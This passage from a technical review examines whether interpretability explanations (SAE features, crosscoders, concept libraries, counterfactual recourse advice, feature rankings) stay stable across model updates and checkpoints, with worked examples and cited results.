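Several studies have tested this on base models, which have only gone through pretraining, and the chat models that developers make from them. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, replaced a chat model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, an SAE from the base model did almost as well as one trained on the chat model, though on Mistral-7B it needed more active features. The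 researchers had to leave out the largest activations, fewer than 1% of the total, because the transferred SAEs reconstructed them very badly. The transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, where the weights of the base and chat versions were unusually far apart.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using TopK SAEs that keep 100 of 65,536 features. The test measured the share of activation variance that the SAEs left unexplained. Switching from web text to chat conversations, with the base model unchanged, raised this share by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. More of the increase came from the new text than from the new model, so a comparison between checkpoints should use the same text for both.

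An SAE can get a good reconstruction score and still describe a model's activations poorly. In some models, a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance, so an SAE can score very well by reconstructing that direction alone. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained. The unexplained share in the other directions is about 1/(1 − w₁) times the unexplained share overall, where w₁ is the dominant direction's share of the variance. For this model the ratio was about 890, so the dominant direction held roughly 99.9% of the variance. An SAE could miss a new concept in the remaining 0.1% without a noticeable drop in its score.

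In the invented case, the frozen SAE would give u a weight of about 0.6 on harmful requests. Most of 0.8w, which accounts for 64% of the squared length of r, would go into the reconstruction residual. An analyst who read only the list of active features would conclude that the model had started to use its old apology feature on harmful requests. This is partly true, but it leaves out the larger part of the change.

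The same uncertainty affects the main conclusion of Galichin and colleagues, that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and doesn't create new ones. They compared the two models on identical tokens and kept those where the models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which was 13% to 17% of tokens depending on the layer. On these tokens, the Jaccard overlap between the active features ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 across models and layers. With 100 features active in each model, this means 18 to 67 shared features. They interpret the low overlap as existing features being used differently, since the SAE still reconstructs the activations. But on the same tokens, the squared reconstruction error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. The part of the activation that the dictionary missed was therefore not much smaller than the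 change they were explaining, and it could include new features. Some of the low overlap may also come from features close to the cutoff for being active.

Their case study of refusal gives stronger evidence that old features matter. Earlier work had found one direction in chat models that controls refusal. In Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues chose the 64 SAE features whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless requests, and combined them to approximate this direction. They removed the approximation from the chat model's activations as the model answered harmful requests. The share of safe answers fell from 100% to about 10%, as low as when they removed the true direction. It fell only to about 70% when they used 64 features chosen in the same way from the base model's activations.

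The dictionary therefore contained features that were important for refusal. But the approximation had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true direction, so it captured only about 26% of the direction's squared length. The remaining 74% could be other old features or something the dictionary lacks. Only 5 of the 64 features appeared on both models' lists, but the inputs also differed. Galichin and colleagues took the chat model's activations from the last token of its chat template and the base model's from a line break, since base models have no template.

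### Training a new dictionary each time

An SAE trained on the new checkpoint can learn a feature for r, which solves the frozen SAE's main problem, but the researcher then has to match the new features to the old ones. *Sparse features through time* did this for checkpoints of Pythia-70M and found matches for many features. Simpler features appeared early in training and more complex ones later.

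However, at Paulo and Belrose's match rate of 42%, about 19,000 of 32,768 features would have no partner in a second SAE trained on the same checkpoint. In the invented case, r correctly counts as new because its cosine similarity with u is 0.6, below the threshold of 0.7. But the matching would not distinguish r from the other roughly 19,000 features that appear new.

Starting every SAE from the same random values might reduce the noise. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had done this for a public collection of Gemma SAEs, and they suspect it explains why another group could match features between neighbouring layers so well. For checkpoints, a shared start is useful if it leads two SAEs to the same local minimum, but features could also match because neither SAE has moved far from its starting values. Some noise also remains, as Li found with two SAEs that had identical starting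 values.

A compromise is to start from the trained SAE and continue training it on the new model's activations. Most features then keep their places in the dictionary, and the researcher can look for those that changed. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* took SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B and trained them further on LLaVA-More, a version of the same model that also accepts images, using 50,000 image-question pairs. It then looked for features that had appeared or changed direction and that responded more strongly to visual input. This method can also require much less data than training a new SAE. Kissane and colleagues adapted their Mistral SAE with only 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million to train one from scratch, and the adapted SAE no longer failed on the largest activations.

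Further training can move an SAE's features even if the model stays the same, for example because the SAE had not fully converged or because the new text is different. To measure this movement, one could train the old SAE for the same length of time on the old model's activations for the new text. If a feature moves as far in this control run as it did on the new model, its movement is not evidence of an update.

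### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. For each piece of text, it takes the activations a_c from every checkpoint c and computes a single set of feature weights f:

f = σ(Σ_c W_enc,c a_c + b_enc),

where σ is a selection rule such as ReLU or JumpReLU. It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation from these shared weights with a separate decoder:

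â_c = W_dec,c f + b_dec,c.

In a crosscoder, a feature has one weight for each input, shared across checkpoints, but a separate direction at each checkpoint. The length of that direction, called the decoder norm, indicates how strongly the checkpoint uses the feature. If the feature doesn't exist at some checkpoint, training should push its norm there towards zero. Crosscoders match features by the inputs on which they are active, whereas features from refitted SAEs are usually matched by direction.

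This difference matters in pretraining. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features were present in the randomly initialized models and gradually decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Around the same step, most features turned by almost 90 degrees. Someone matching features by direction would have mistaken nearly every one of these turns for the loss of one feature and the gain of another. After that, the features turned slowly enough for their directions to stay recognisably similar until the end of training.

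The crosscoder rebuilt each checkpoint's activations about as well as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone. Ge and colleagues also checked whether the decoder norm reflects a feature's real strength. For each feature and checkpoint, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the model's activations whether the feature was active. The classifier's error correlated with the norm at −0.87 on average, so features with larger norms were generally easier to detect in the model.

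They found that some features emerged gradually and others abruptly. Features that respond to the preceding token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features that recognise repeated patterns mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Once formed, most features had a norm above 0.3 in more than 60% of the checkpoints. This measure of persistence depends on which checkpoints are used, and 20 of the 32 come from before step 10,000. A feature that formed at step 14,000 and survived to the end would exist for 90% of training but appear in at most 12 checkpoints, or 38%.

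Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used pairs and triplets of checkpoints instead. They studied subject-verb agreement in three models with about a billion parameters. They measured how much each feature contributed at each checkpoint by estimating the effect of removing it, then expressed this as a share of the feature's total contribution across the checkpoints. Early in training, Pythia-1B relied on features for particular words or word endings. Later it relied more on features for grammatical categories, and the features continued to change after accuracy had levelled off.

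One of the features Bayazit and colleagues found, active mainly on the word "man", had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. It would seem to have persisted if only the first and last checkpoints were compared, and to have vanished if only the first two were. A crosscoder trained on just two of the checkpoints might not have learned the feature. They acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can influence the conclusions, but found that the general pattern held when they compared pairs with triplets.

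Adding a checkpoint means retraining the crosscoder, and the new dictionary may divide up the old checkpoints differently. An auditor who receives a new release every few months would therefore have to redo the earlier comparisons or accept that the features in them don't correspond to the latest ones. The memory and compute needed also grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

### When a shared feature looks new

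Crosscoders seemed especially useful for finding what fine-tuning adds. If a feature has a large norm in the chat model and almost none in the base model, one would expect it to represent something the chat model learned. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the usual training penalty can produce the same pattern for features that exist in both models. For a feature with weight f, the penalty is proportional to

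f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖),

where d_base and d_chat are its directions in the two models. This is an L1 penalty, and it causes two kinds of error.

In **complete shrinkage**, the penalty reduces a feature's norm to zero in a model that represents the concept weakly. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. With f fixed at 1, training the crosscoder minimises (strength − n)² + λn for each norm n, so the best norm is the strength minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. If λ = 0.6, the norms are 0.7 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model represents the concept at 30% of the chat model's strength.

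In **latent decoupling**, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into separate features. Suppose both models represent the concept with strength 1. One shared feature with a norm of 1 in each model adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are active on the same inputs also add 1 + 1 = 2, and they reconstruct the activations equally well. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the dictionary that shows the concept as shared.

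To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a feature that looks exclusive to the chat model and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model and divide the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.3, the true relative strength. Applying the test separately to the base model's reconstruction and residual distinguishes the two errors, because a decoupled concept appears in the reconstruction and a shrunken one in the residual.

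They trained a crosscoder with the L1 penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the test. They propose replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest weights across a batch of inputs. Splitting a shared concept into two features then uses two of those weights instead of one, and nothing directly shrinks the norms. Most of the apparently exclusive features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test.

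The corrected features also had more effect on behaviour. Minder and colleagues added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's normal ones. They ranked 3,176 features from each crosscoder by how exclusive to the chat model their norms made them look. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the distance over the first few tokens of an answer, and the bottom half closed only 6%. With the L1 penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

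BatchTopK brings back hard selection, which made features depend more on the seed in Paulo and Belrose's tests on ordinary SAEs. A BatchTopK crosscoder may therefore identify shared features better but be less reproducible. The L1 problem may also affect results from pretraining. Bayazit and colleagues describe a loss with the same penalty. If the penalty shrinks a feature's direction to zero at one checkpoint, removing the feature there has no effect, so some of their checkpoint-specific features could be weak shared ones.

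Minder and colleagues point out that even a corrected crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs. This is because the crosscoder gives each feature one weight for all the models. In the invented case, u was active on apologies and r is active on harmful requests, so the crosscoder would classify r as exclusive to the new model, even if r were equal to u. A frozen SAE would classify r as an old feature with a new use in both cases. Frozen SAEs and crosscoders therefore give different answers about whether fine-tuning creates features partly because the two methods define "new" differently.

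### Fixing the vocabulary before training

The other designs look for features in a finished model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, instead decide on the concepts first and train the model to use them. They collected descriptive tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a program to label text with them. They then trained Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of these concepts just before its output. The model's score for each possible output token y is an exact sum:

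score(y) = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y),

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is a residual for everything the concepts don't cover.

Because the library stays the same, an auditor can compare the contribution of "state elections" at two checkpoints without matching anything, although a list of only the top few concepts could still change abruptly when contributions are nearly tied. Madsen and colleagues present this as an answer to the problem of equally good models having different explanations, since training runs that produce different parameters still share the same concepts and the same way of adding up contributions. They report that the approach reduces performance only slightly and that the reduction doesn't grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

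A concept can keep the same name across checkpoints while its meaning changes. Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a description for people paired with a variable inside the model. The description stays fixed across checkpoints, but training can change the variable. Their example is a "sports" variable that also carries hidden information about gender, a problem known as concept leakage. If an update increased the leakage, the contribution of "sports" to some outputs could rise even if the model relied on sports no more than before.

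Like the frozen SAE, the fixed library can't name a concept that isn't already in it. In the invented case, if the library contains refusal and the model learns to use that concept as intended, refusal's contribution will rise. Otherwise the change will go into the residual or leak into related concepts. Every explanation includes the residual, so an auditor can at least check whether it has grown. But this design is only available for models trained this way, and it explains the last step of the computation, not how earlier layers computed the concepts.

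## Does advice for changing a decision survive a model update?

Counterfactual explanations avoid the matching problem, because an applicant's income and debts mean the same thing at every checkpoint. Their difficulty is that an update moves the boundary of the allowed set. For an input x and a distance d, the explanation is

x*(θ) = arg min d(x, x′), over all x′ that model θ accepts.

Advice to raise an income or repay a debt can take months to follow, and the lender may deploy a new checkpoint before the applicant reapplies.

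After an update, the new model may reject someone who followed the old advice, which makes that advice invalid. The best advice under the new model may also be to make a very different change, which is a jump. Either problem can occur without the other.

### Invalid advice and advice that jumps

Suppose a model rejects an applicant but would approve them if they either raised their income by 1.00 or repaid 1.02 of debt, in units chosen so that one unit of either takes the same effort. In the coordinates (extra income, debt repaid), the applicant starts at (0, 0), and the two acceptance regions are 1.00 and 1.02 away. The table shows three small updates to this model.

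| Model | Income needed | Repayment needed | Does the old advice work? | Best advice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.02 | Yes | (1.00, 0) | 1.00 |
| Income requirement rises by 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | No | (1.01, 0) | 1.01 |
| Repayment requirement falls by 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.99 | Yes | (0, 0.99) | 0.99 |
| Income requirement rises by 0.03 | 1.03 | 1.02 | No | (0, 1.02) | 1.02 |

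In the last row, the shortest distance to a passing point rises by only 0.02, but the recommended point moves by 1.43, which is further than the applicant originally had to go. Because the distance is a minimum, it can't change by more than the boundaries move unless a whole region disappears, as in the earlier example of a score that peaked just above the pass mark.

Invalidating the advice also takes less movement than making it jump. The distances to the two regions differ by 0.02, so by the half-gap rule the income region stays nearest if both requirements move by less than 0.01. But the old advice lies exactly on the boundary, so any rise in the income requirement makes it invalid.

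The new best advice can also be wrong for someone who has already started. If an applicant has raised their income by 0.50 when the requirement rises to 1.03, they need only another 0.53, whereas switching to debt would require the full 1.02. The lender should therefore recompute the advice from where the applicant is now.

For some linear models, a small update can't cause a jump. Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*, studied linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. If an update turns the boundary by an angle α, they prove that the nearest counterfactual moves by at most

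√8 × ‖x‖ × √(1 − cos α).

For a turn of one degree, this is about 3.5% of the length of x. One proposal is to explain an update by comparing counterfactuals before and after it, on the assumption that slightly different computations give slightly different counterfactuals. The theorem supports this assumption for linear models, but the example with two regions shows that it fails in general. In one test of the proposal, a linear model of house prices was refitted after adding areas with more air pollution, and the counterfactuals differed almost only in the pollution feature. That is a good result, but the test doesn't cover the case where the assumption fails, because a linear model has no second region for the counterfactual to jump to.

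### The first measurements

Most studies hold the old advice fixed and check whether a new model would accept someone who followed it, so they measure invalidity and can't detect jumps in the advice. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) trained a model on one dataset, generated advice for everyone it rejected, and then trained a second model of the same type on a later or corrected dataset.

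On bail records from 1978 and 1980, 98% of the advice from Wachter's method failed under the second model when both models were logistic regressions. The failure rate was 91% for a small neural network and 0.1% for a larger one. All these models were at least 94% accurate, so accuracy did not indicate whether the advice would still work. On credit data with corrected records, the method's failure rate ranged from 0% to 37%.

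Rawal and colleagues also derive a formula for a simple case. Suppose the search for advice goes past a linear boundary by a random distance that follows an exponential distribution with average 1/ρ. If the boundary then moves away from the applicants by δ, the invalid share is

1 − e^(−ρδ).

When the decision boundary moves by as much as the advice overshoots it on average, 63% of the advice fails. Advice that goes further past the boundary fails less often but requires a larger change.

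Advice can fail after a model update even if the training data stay the same. *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (Black, 2021) found that counterfactuals for deep networks often failed after retraining with new starting weights or with one training example left out. Moving the counterfactual further from the original input didn't reliably help. Counterfactuals were more likely to survive when the model was confident at the new point and its output changed slowly around it.

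Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed the first method that plans for an update. Their method, ROAR, chooses the advice x′ that minimises

max over δ in Δ of [ℓ(f_(w+δ)(x′), 1) + λ c(x′, x)].

Here w holds the model's weights, Δ is a set of possible changes to them, ℓ is the loss when the model doesn't approve x′, and c is the cost of the advice. The algorithm alternates between finding the change in Δ that most increases the loss for the current advice and adjusting the advice to work under that change. For a neural network, it uses a linear approximation of the network from LIME. The table shows the results for a neural network. Before the update, 100% of the advice from Wachter's method was valid.

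| What changed in the data | Wachter's method: cost | Invalid after update | ROAR: cost | Invalid before update | Invalid after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected credit records | 0.55 | 53% | 1.83 | 22% | 28% |
| Small-business loans from later years | 3.78 | 48% | 4.90 | 2% | 3% |
| Students from another school | 10.09 | 52% | 21.05 | 0% | 3% |

ROAR's advice lasted much better, but its cost was 1.3 to 3.3 times as high here, whereas Upadhyay and colleagues report no substantial increase. On the credit data, 22% of ROAR's advice failed even on the model it was meant for, probably because the linear approximation was poor.

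### Eight kinds of update

Later methods are designed for different kinds of update, and their developers usually tested them on updates they chose themselves. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested them all on the same updates. They trained five small neural networks on each of four datasets and built 200 changed versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. The eight kinds included new seeds, resampled training data, different architectures and small random changes to the parameters. Each method generated its advice once, and every changed network then classified it.

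The table gives the results for a home-credit dataset and a breast cancer dataset. The breast cancer dataset is a common test, although nobody can act on advice to change tumour measurements. "Still valid" is the average share of initially valid advice that still led to the desired decision with the changed networks. Distance is the average change per feature, relative to that feature's typical spread.

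| Method | What it plans for | Credit: still valid | Credit: distance | Cancer: still valid | Cancer: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method | No change | 52.1% | 0.435 | 67.8% | 1.157 |
| APΔS | Random small parameter changes | 94.7% | 0.363 | 58.5% | 0.689 |
| ROAR | Worst change to a local linear model | 92.7% | 0.477 | 94.9% | 1.232 |
| BetaRCE | A chosen type of retraining | 97.8% | 0.920 | 97.0% | 1.860 |
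| RNCE | Every small parameter change | 99.2% | 0.948 | 98.5% | 1.571 |
| RobX (balanced) | Unstable predictions near the new point | 100.0% | 0.959 | 99.9% | 1.917 |

Ordinary counterfactuals make an update look much larger than it is. On average across the four datasets and eight kinds of change, the changed networks' predictions differed from the original networks' on about 3% of test inputs, but about 40% of the advice from Wachter's method no longer produced the intended decision. The method searches for points just past the decision boundary, where predictions change most easily.

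Some methods' guarantees cover only the kind of model change the method was designed for. On the cancer data, 94% of APΔS's advice survived small parameter changes, but only 11% survived retraining with a new seed. Kostrzewa and Zięba tried to extend the protection to retraining by widening the range of parameter changes to match the distance between independently trained networks. This made the range 80 to 100 times as wide, and APΔS found no advice for any case they tried. A range wide enough to include networks from other seeds also includes many that behave nothing like the original.

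*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) introduced BetaRCE, a method that accounts for retraining directly. In the benchmark, it trained 32 networks on resampled data and searched for advice that at least 90% of such networks would accept. If fewer than 90% would accept a given piece of advice, the chance that all 32 would accept it would be under 3.5%. The guarantee applies only to the type of retraining that produced the 32 networks, but at least 91% of the method's advice survived each kind of change on each dataset.

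RobX, from *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022), did best. At least 99.4% of its advice survived each kind of model change, although it uses neither retrained networks nor a range of parameters. It makes small random changes to a proposed point and checks that the current model's predictions stay high and steady. If they don't, it moves the point towards a training example that passes.

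None of the eight kinds of change continues training from the original parameters, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether advice survives from one checkpoint to the next. The small parameter changes come closest, altering 0.95% of predictions compared with 4.6% for a new seed, but they were in random directions, and training moves parameters in a particular direction. For example, if fine-tuning on recent defaults makes a lender's model stricter, the decision boundary will move away from most rejected applicants at once.

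### The price of lasting advice

On the credit data, RobX's advice was 2.2 times as far from the original input as Wachter's. APΔS's advice was closer than Wachter's and far more robust, so Wachter's method can't have been finding the nearest points by this measure of distance. The ratio therefore doesn't isolate the extra distance that robustness requires, which we would need exact solutions to measure.

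*Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) gives a method for finding optimal robust advice for logistic regression and similar models. The method minimises the same worst-case sum as ROAR, which is the loss plus a weighted penalty for the size of the advised change. With a limit on the total change in the model's weights, ROAR's result was 21% to 100% above the minimum on one credit dataset and 1.6 to 26 times the minimum on small-business loans. Some of the apparent disadvantage of robust advice is therefore due to poor optimisation.

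Their theorem is also stated for other ways of limiting the change, but the proof assumes that the worst update alters a single weight. This is true when the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, as in their experiments, but not when it applies to the Euclidean length of the change. For the input (1, 1), lowering one weight by 1 lowers the score by 1, while lowering both by about 0.71, a change of the same length, lowers it by about 1.41.

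Even with exact solutions, wider protection costs more. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for advice that works for every model whose training loss is within about ε of the best. For a linear model with weights θ and approval threshold t, the advice x′ must satisfy

θᵀx′ − √(2ε x′ᵀH⁻¹x′) ≥ t,

where H measures how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. The square root is the most that any of these models could lower the score. It is largest in directions where the data say little about the right weights. Turbal and colleagues prove that the distance to the best advice strictly increases with ε.

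They also prove that this advice is unique and moves no further than the applicant does, so it can't jump when the input changes. But the proof assumes that the set of acceptable points is convex, and with a neural network it may not be. Robust advice can therefore still jump. In the two-region example, a lender could add a safety margin of 0.05 to both requirements and advise the applicant to raise their income by 1.05. That advice still works if the income requirement rises to 1.03. But with the same margin, a new applicant in the same position would then need a change of 1.08 in income or 1.07 in debt, so the best advice would switch to debt.

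### Who should pay for it?

Robust methods make applicants do extra work to allow for updates that the lender chooses. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that this burden falls unevenly. Across 36 datasets, settings that produced more lasting advice usually also had larger differences between demographic groups in the effort required. They attribute this to advice that pushes everyone to resemble the kinds of applicants who are most often approved. Part of the effect may arise because they measure absolute differences, so doubling everyone's effort would double the difference between groups.

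Their alternative is for the lender to train several equally good models and deploy the one that honours the most old advice. If a randomly chosen model would accept a person's advice with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent models accepts it is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.5 and three models, this is 87.5%. But the lender can deploy only one model for everyone, and different applicants' advice may work under different models. In the experiments, choosing among 10 models still helped, especially when about half of the advice would otherwise have survived.

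Upadhyay and colleagues had rejected constraining the new model so that old advice still works, because a bank could lose money on a less accurate model. Choosing only among models with nearly equal loss largely answers that objection. The advice can still jump, however, because, as Artelt and colleagues point out, old advice can still work under the new model when a closer alternative has appeared.

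### When the advice is evidence

Old advice can also fail when the scoring model hasn't changed. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) studies settings where people compete for limited places. If many applicants improve their scores, the acceptance threshold can rise. An auditor who compares only the parameters of two checkpoints would miss this change, so the comparison should include the threshold.

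An auditor can test whether the old advice is still valid by running the new model on it, without generating new explanations. This avoids a second selection, but the failure rate alone is a poor measure of the harm. The auditor also needs to know how much more people would have to change. In the two-region example, a rise of 0.01 in the income requirement and a rise of 1.00 would each count as one failure.

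Developers can also train models to give misleading counterfactuals, such as ones that change drastically after a tiny change to the input. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) warns that this could hide unfair treatment of a group. Reasonable advice for a few applicants chosen by the lender is therefore weak evidence that an update is harmless. Auditors should choose the applicants themselves, repeat the search from slightly altered inputs, and check whether the changes needed for approval have grown more for some groups than for others.

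## What makes explanations more stable, and what does it cost?

Advice with a safety margin stays valid through more updates, but the applicant has to make a larger change to follow it. Other ways of stabilizing explanations also have drawbacks. Small repairs, such as rank stabilization for SAEs or CEAP's more accurate edge scores, don't change the selection rule. More extensive methods change the objective, average over many models, return several answers, vote over subsets of the examples, or report groups instead of single items.

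### Adding curvature to the objective

With an L1 penalty, a tiny change in the activation can move all the weight between two nearly identical SAE features. The adaptive elastic-net SAE of Chaudhry and colleagues adds a quadratic penalty, which makes an even split cheaper than an uneven one. For an activation x and feature directions D, the ideal weights h minimise

½‖x − Dh‖² + λ₁ Σ wᵢ|hᵢ| + λ₂‖h‖².

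Here λ₁ controls sparsity and λ₂ controls curvature. The factors wᵢ adjust the L1 penalty for each feature. Training keeps a running average of every feature's activity and lowers the penalty on the most active ones, so their weights shrink less. (The paper says at one point that highly active features pay more, but its formula does the opposite.)

If D and the wᵢ stay fixed, the ideal weights for two activations satisfy

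‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ ‖x₁ − x₂‖ / (2√(2λ₂)).

To prove this, let Δx and Δh be the two differences. The conditions for a minimum imply that ‖DΔh‖² + 2λ₂‖Δh‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖ × ‖DΔh‖. Since ‖Δx‖ × ‖DΔh‖ − ‖DΔh‖² is always at most ‖Δx‖²/4, it follows that 2λ₂‖Δh‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖²/4, which gives the bound.

The bound still allows the weights to move 35 times as far as the activation when λ₂ = 0.0001, the setting that Chaudhry and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B. In the earlier example of two near-duplicate features, moving the activation by 0.016 shifted a weight of 0.8 from one feature to the other. At this setting, the same shift takes a movement of 0.032, which is the maximum rate the theorem allows. With λ₂ = 0.01, the weights after the original 0.016 movement would be about 0.400 and 0.392 instead of 0.8 and 0. That is far more stable, but both features are now active where one would do. Chaudhry and colleagues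 warn that if λ₂ is too large, the weights stop being sparse and the features become hard to interpret.

Their experiments compared the new SAE with a TopK SAE on two language models. A dead feature is one that is never active, and explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs.

| Model and approximate number of active features | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, elastic net |
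|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia-70M, 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia-70M, 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

The elastic net left fewer features dead than TopK in five of the six comparisons but reconstructed the activations less well in all six. On Llama with about 32 active features, it explained less than half as much variance as TopK. TopK probably left more features dead here than it would in normal use, because Chaudhry and colleagues left out the extra loss that developers usually add to revive dead features.

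These results concern how much of the dictionary the SAE uses, not how often its active features change. The theorem does address stability, but only for a fixed dictionary and the ideal weights, which the SAE's encoder approximates. It could therefore apply when researchers use one frozen SAE on two checkpoints, but not when they retrain the SAE for each.

### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, a method for ranking features when the ranking depends on the training seed. It trains M models from different seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and ranks the features by the mean over all M models. Like any such average, it ranks interchangeable features as tied.

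The number of models needed depends on how close two features are. Let Δ be the difference between their average importances over all the models that training could produce, and let σ be the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. Averaging over M models reduces the standard deviation to σ/√M. If the averages are roughly normal, the ensemble puts the two features in the wrong order with probability Φ(−Δ√M/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Keeping this probability at or below 5% requires

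M ≥ 2.71 × σ²/Δ².

When Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. Halving Δ quadruples the number needed, and for exactly tied features no number is enough. Comparing two ensembles also requires a stricter target, because two independent ensembles that are each wrong 5% of the time will disagree 9.5% of the time.

Caraker and colleagues tested DASH on synthetic data with groups of correlated features. The table shows how often the order of two features in the same group flipped at three levels of correlation.

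| Method | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Pairs ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 16.0% | 16.4% | 18.7% | 40 of 40 |
| One model, SHAP values averaged over resampled data | 16.2% | 16.1% | 18.8% | 40 of 40 |
| DASH with 25 models | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 40 of 40 |
| One model, skipping pairs with overlapping confidence intervals | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% | About 22 of 40 |

Estimating one model's SHAP values more carefully didn't reduce the flips, because they came from differences between models. Skipping uncertain pairs gave the lowest flip rates but left almost half the pairs unranked.

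The paper's summary gives a flip rate below 1% with 25 models, but its table contradicts this. Some pairs also need many more models. For the two tumour measurements whose order flipped 48% of the time in single models, Δ is about 0.15σ, so the formula requires about 120 models. With 25 models, their order still flipped 29.8% of the time. The paper reports a rate of 0% with 50 models, although the formula predicts errors in about 14% of ensembles. The reported rate may be 0% because the test had only 50 models to draw from.

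Training 25 models takes little compute for small tables of data but a lot for a large language model. To reduce this, Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with 5 models and adding more only if some pairs remain uncertain. They estimate that this takes about 12 models on average.

A bigger problem for an auditor is that DASH doesn't explain the checkpoint under audit. In Caraker and colleagues' lending example, income and debt-to-income ratio swap places as the main reason for a refusal when the seed changes. They recommend telling the applicant that the two are jointly the main risk factors. That explanation describes the ensemble correctly, but it gives the wrong reason for the refusal if the deployed model relied almost entirely on income. They acknowledge the difference and suggest that someone debugging a deployed model should report its own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

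### Reporting every close contender

A method can also explain the actual checkpoint and return more than one answer when several are close. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, give a rule for deciding which answers to include. Let w be the list of scores, one for each candidate, and choose a tolerance ε. For each candidate j, find the smallest movement of the whole list that would put j ahead of every rival by at least ε/√2. The rule reports j if that movement is shorter than ε:

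report = {j : dist(w, R_j) < ε}, where R_j = {v : v_j ≥ v_ℓ + ε/√2 for every ℓ ≠ j}.

The best candidate always qualifies. If two lists of scores are less than ε apart, their reports are guaranteed to share at least one candidate.

The three-feature example has scores of 0.60, 0.41 and 0.40 for a, b and c, and the method selects two features. The candidates are therefore the three pairs:

- {a, b}, with a total of 1.01
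- {a, c}, with a total of 1.00
- {b, c}, with a total of 0.81

The shortest way to put {a, c} ahead of {a, b} by ε/√2 is to raise one total and lower the other by the same amount, a movement of (0.01 + ε/√2)/√2. This is shorter than ε when ε is above about 0.0141, so with ε = 0.02 the report contains both {a, b} and {a, c}. It also contains {b, c} only when ε is above about 0.377.

On the earlier path between two checkpoints, b falls by 0.02t and c rises by 0.02t. With ε = 0.01, the reports are:

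| t | Total of {a, b} | Total of {a, c} | Ordinary report | Inflated report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.010 | 1.000 | {a, b} | {a, b} |
| 0.2 | 1.006 | 1.004 | {a, b} | {a, b} and {a, c} |
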